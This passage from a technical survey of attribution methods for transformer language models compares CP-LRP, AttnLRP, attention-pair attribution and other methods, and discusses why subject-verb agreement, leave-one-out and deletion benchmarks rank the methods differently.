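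To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared the effects in the real model with those in the version with fixed terms. One layer later, the directions of the two effects agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The sizes of the effects were less accurate than their directions, and the researchers suspect that the constant divisors are the cause. This is compatible with RelP's high correlations, because correlation is insensitive to overall size.

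The graphs cannot show why a head attended where it did. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the word came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because that name followed "Aunt". When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the letter back to option B but does not show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

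### Crediting pairs of features for an attention score

In a follow-up, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the attention scores separately. They write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, f_a and g_b, and multiply them out:

```
score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a · W g_b  +  terms for biases and errors
```

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one from each position, so the product does not have to be divided between query and key. BiLRP avoids the division in the same way for pairs of inputs. The attention method also records how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, which links the scores to the content the heads copy.

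For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded to names in general and especially to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The content available for copying stayed the same, yet the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This is direct evidence that features can influence the output through attention scores, an effect that methods with constant attention weights leave out.

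Another case shows that tracing the value path alone can miss the step that determines the answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. Both times the answer drew on features of the word "banana", but these features did not make clear why the answers differed. Different heads carried them, with some attending to "banana" when the colour matched and others when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

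According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has built a version of such graphs with separate nodes for attention, which is available for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

However, pair scores explain the attention score before the softmax, and the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A feature pair that adds 10 to every token's score would rank first for each token, even though the softmax cancels its effect completely. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the pairs for the other tokens by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the pairs that determined which tokens received more attention.

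## Why tests rank the methods differently

Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP in every test they ran. Later results were mixed. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, found that it did much better than CP-LRP on Llama models but worse on GPT-2. A study by You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed much better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores on short film reviews, but AttnLRP did slightly better in a deletion test on the same reviews.

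These tests measure different things. Arras and colleagues checked whether the most relevant word was the one expected from the grammar. A comparison with leave-one-out scores checks whether relevance matches the effect of removing a single word. A deletion test checks whether the order of the scores predicts the effect of removing many words.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues collected 29,000 examples of subject-verb agreement from real text. For each one, they explained the difference between the model's scores for the verb form it predicted and the opposite form, such as "is" and "are". A parser, a program that analyses grammar, marked the verb's subject, which counted as the right answer. They used only examples where the model had chosen the correct form.

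The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. An example scores 1 if the subject has the highest relevance, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. "Gradient" ranks words by the size of the gradient alone. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.718 | 0.149 |
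| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

The methods rank in the same order on both sizes of GPT-2, and AttnLRP leads on both sizes of Llama, so the difference between the model families is unlikely to be due to chance. Arras and colleagues could not explain it, since most of the families' components are similar.

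Llama has gated feed-forward layers, unlike GPT-2. In the ablation by Achtibat and colleagues on LLaMA 2, the equal split of relevance in these layers accounted for nearly half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP. This split may therefore explain much of the gap on Llama, but it cannot explain why AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on BERT, which, like GPT-2, has no gated layers.

Another possible explanation is the marker that Llama places at the start of every text. In sample heatmaps for the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave this marker high relevance. CP-LRP may do the same, because it also holds attention weights constant. On that model, CP-LRP ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 69% of examples, but its mean reciprocal rank was only 0.533, so exactly one token must have outranked the subject in at least 31% of examples. For AttnLRP, the same calculation gives at most 22%. Ranking the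 tokens without the marker would show whether it is the one outranking the subject.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit had the best mean reciprocal rank, but CP-LRP placed a larger share of its positive relevance on the subject, 0.367 against 0.342. Under another measure, a token was correct if it was part of the subject and had positive relevance, or was outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit all did worse than random scores by this measure. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure was at fault, because words other than the subject can also support the right verb.

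The benchmark assumes that the model relies on the grammatical subject. As in the agreement tests on LSTMs, a sentence can contain other clues to the verb's number. Other words can also help the model find the subject. In "the keys that the man lost", the word "that" may help a later attention head attend to "keys". Relevance on "that" would then be accurate, but the benchmark counts it as an error. AttnLRP sends relevance to the words that direct attention, so this penalizes it especially and makes its lead on Llama more notable.

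Changing the subject's number, for example from "keys" to "key", would test the assumption that the model uses the subject to choose the verb form in each sentence. If the model switches to the other form, the assumption holds for that sentence. Unlike a sentence with a missing word, the altered sentence remains ordinary English up to the verb.

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the parser makes mistakes and that some sentences contain typing or grammatical errors, but they argue that this should not noticeably affect the comparison between methods. That seems right, because a wrong label usually lowers the score of every method that would have found the real subject.

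### Removing one word or many

You et al. used two BERT models that others had trained to classify film reviews, one for the short reviews of SST and one for the longer reviews of IMDB. To remove a token, they hid it from the attention heads. For each review, they correlated a method's scores with the leave-one-out scores. They also ran the deletion test in both orders. The deletion columns show the area between the two resulting curves, and a larger area is better.

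| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

The most informative row is the first, where leave-one-out scores on IMDB did less than half as well in the deletion test as either LRP method. When the leave-one-out reference ranks words this badly for deletion, a method can agree with it closely and still do poorly in the deletion test, or disagree with it and do well.

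Redundancy can cause leave-one-out scores to miss words that together determine the output. Suppose a review calls both the acting and the script "superb", and an attention head divides its weight equally between the two occurrences. Each occurrence has a value of 1, and the other words have negligible weight, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the experimenter hides one "superb", the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Each occurrence therefore has a leave-one-out score of zero, even though hiding both lowers the output to 0.

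| | First "superb" | Second "superb" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CP-LRP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

AttnLRP loses half the relevance in the softmax here because the two attention weights receive equal relevance, which cancels at the scores. It still ranks both words above the rest. Leave-one-out ranks them the same as words that have no effect, so a deletion test that follows its order may not delete them until late. A long review usually expresses its verdict many times, which would explain why leave-one-out did so badly on IMDB. The low correlations there may reflect the weakness of leave-one-out as a reference as much as the weakness of the two LRP methods.

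When words depend on each other, as a gate and its signal do, their leave-one-out scores add up to more than the words contribute together. If "very" only strengthens "good", removing either word removes the strengthening, so both scores include it.

The deletion test handles redundancy better because it removes words cumulatively, but it measures each word's effect only after the words ranked above it are gone. On IMDB, You et al. also removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save computation, but calculated leave-one-out scores for single tokens. The two IMDB columns therefore differ in the number of tokens removed at a time as well as in the procedure.

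The two directions of the deletion test also rank the methods differently on SST. When the most relevant words were removed first, the output fell further with AttnLRP's ordering (an area of 0.05) than with CP-LRP's (0.22). When the least relevant words were removed first, CP-LRP's ordering preserved the output better (1.00 against 0.88). AttnLRP was therefore better at finding words whose removal lowers the output, and CP-LRP at finding words that can be removed with little effect. These advantages largely cancel in the combined score, which is 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP.

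### The same change can improve one score and worsen the other

You et al. then switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP layer by layer. For some of the combinations they tried on BERT's 12 layers, the table gives the correlation with leave-one-out, followed by the deletion score.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22, 0.83 | 0.25, 6.36 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.36, 0.68 | 0.30, 6.33 |
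| 7 to 12 | 0.55, 0.77 | 0.26, 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26, 0.86 | 0.20, 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52, 0.98 | 0.26, 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52, 0.79 | 0.26, 6.75 |

On SST, holding the weights constant in layers 7 to 12 alone produced the whole improvement in correlation. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this only for the middle layers, because holding the weights constant in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

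The same change to the last two layers raised the IMDB deletion score from 6.36 to 6.67, most of the way to CP-LRP's result. In the first eight layers, it had the opposite effect, raising the correlation and slightly lowering the deletion score. The two standards do not always conflict. Constant weights in layers 2 to 12 improved on AttnLRP by both standards on both datasets, though the correlation on IMDB barely improved.

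The ablation also shows that the deletion result on SST is weak evidence for either method. Using AttnLRP's rules in the first layer and CP-LRP's in all the others gave 0.98, well above either method alone. Switching that first layer to constant attention weights lowered the score by 0.19, almost five times the 0.04 gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

### Inputs with holes in them

Removal tests also assume that the model treats the shortened text as a normal input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a formal condition. It calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions within a set tolerance and the model has been trained to handle inputs altered in that way. By this standard, a deletion test on an ordinary model can fail however good the explanation is, because the model was not trained on shortened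 text.

How the experimenter removes a word therefore matters. BERT's original training did at least include texts with some words replaced by placeholders. Zeroed embeddings and words hidden from attention in the middle of a sentence are less like the inputs a language model is trained on.

Tests also differ in whether the attention weights may change after the removal. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports tests run both ways. In one version, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text. In the other, it reuses the weights from the original text, so the removal affects only the content that the heads copy.

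In the example with two occurrences of "superb", removing one leaves the output at 1 if the head recomputes its attention weights. If the original weights are kept, the output falls by 0.5, which equals the removed word's CP-LRP score. CP-LRP also treats the weights as fixed, so it should have an advantage when the test keeps them fixed. A test that recomputes the weights includes the shifts in attention that CP-LRP leaves out and AttnLRP is designed to capture. However, a softmax rule based on the slope at the original weights can miss large shifts.

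Huang and Chan's results show how much a method's rank can depend on whether the model recomputes attention after words are removed, though they did not test either LRP method. They compared nine methods on Llama 3.1 8B, removing each word with a probability that rose with its score. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking a token's content, came eighth when the model recomputed attention, behind random scores, but first when it kept the original attention weights. Keeping those weights moved their own method, Grad-ELLM, from first to seventh. On Mistral 7B, however, Grad-ELLM came first in both versions.

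Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an earlier test of this kind, which kept each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gave high scores overall kept more of the text and so preserved the output better. On the IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a better result (0.132) than DeepLIFT (0.087), which kept 20. Huang and Chan therefore rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words.

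### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies have not settled whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP ranks higher. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* found that they performed almost equally well on 60 language-model errors from four benchmarks. The researchers masked input tokens in order of relevance until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. In one case, a model used a comma although the prompt had forbidden commas. Both LRP methods gave high relevance to "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which described the topic and style of the text.

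This test has an advantage over a general deletion score because it measures whether the explanation helps to undo a particular error. But masking can also stop the model from producing the wrong token by damaging the prompt, and 60 cases are too few to conclude much from a difference of 0.3 tokens.

The methods' order can also change from model to model within one study. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) explained how three models identify human cell types from gene activity. Two were language models that read a cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity. The third, scGPT, was a transformer built for gene data. The table shows the area between the deletion curves.

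| Attention rule or method | Pythia, 410M | Gemma 2, 2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention weights, as in CP-LRP | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP's rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

The two attention rules' results differ by at most 15%, and either rule is a far safer choice than Integrated Gradients, which almost matched them on Pythia but failed on the other two models. For Gemma, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined constant attention weights with the equal split in the gated feed-forward layers. Constant weights then performed better, which is consistent with the suspicion that CP-LRP's weakness on Llama lies partly in those layers, though one model is not enough to confirm it.

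Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested another model, which predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with constant weights in one component left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of adding up the scores. For each cell-type model, they chose the rules by deletion score. This is sensible if the aim is to find genes whose removal matters, but it does not show that the chosen rules give each gene the right share of relevance.

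The type of task can change the ranking too. Jantsch and colleagues tested word scores on Llama 3.1 8B by removing the highest-scoring words and, separately, by keeping only those words. DePass, another method that decomposes the output, scored 59.2 on questions whose answers were in a short passage. On film reviews it scored −15.8, while a random order scored 1.5. They attribute the difference to the evidence in a review being spread over many words instead of one answer. Their own method came first on both tasks, but they did not compare it with CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

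Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, apply Integrated Gradients to whole blocks of a layer. They compute how much each token contributes to each attention head's output and how much each head contributes to the layer's output, then multiply the two. This treats the attention block as one unit, much as You and colleagues had proposed for LRP. The *LIG* test on BERT-base checks the method's internal consistency by comparing these products with the contributions obtained by applying Integrated Gradients to the entire layer at once. It includes no scores for CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

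*Matryoshka attribution* learns to rank a model's internal components (heads, feed-forward blocks or the connections between them) by importance. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, replaces the others with their values from a second prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer. On a public benchmark with four models, it significantly outperformed AttnLRP, RelP and Integrated Gradients.

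The benchmark replaces components the same way training does, so the method learns almost exactly what the test measures. Leave-one-out had a similar advantage in the word-deletion tests on LSTMs. The learned order also describes a whole task, whereas LRP explains a single prediction without any training.

The paper cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that bears on conservation. It covers attribution methods whose scores add up to the change in the output and are linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated Gradients has both properties. The theorem shows that such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to certain changes in its input. LRP is not linear in this sense in general, so the theorem does not automatically cover it. But it does show that a method can divide the whole output among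 the inputs without predicting what happens when one of them changes.
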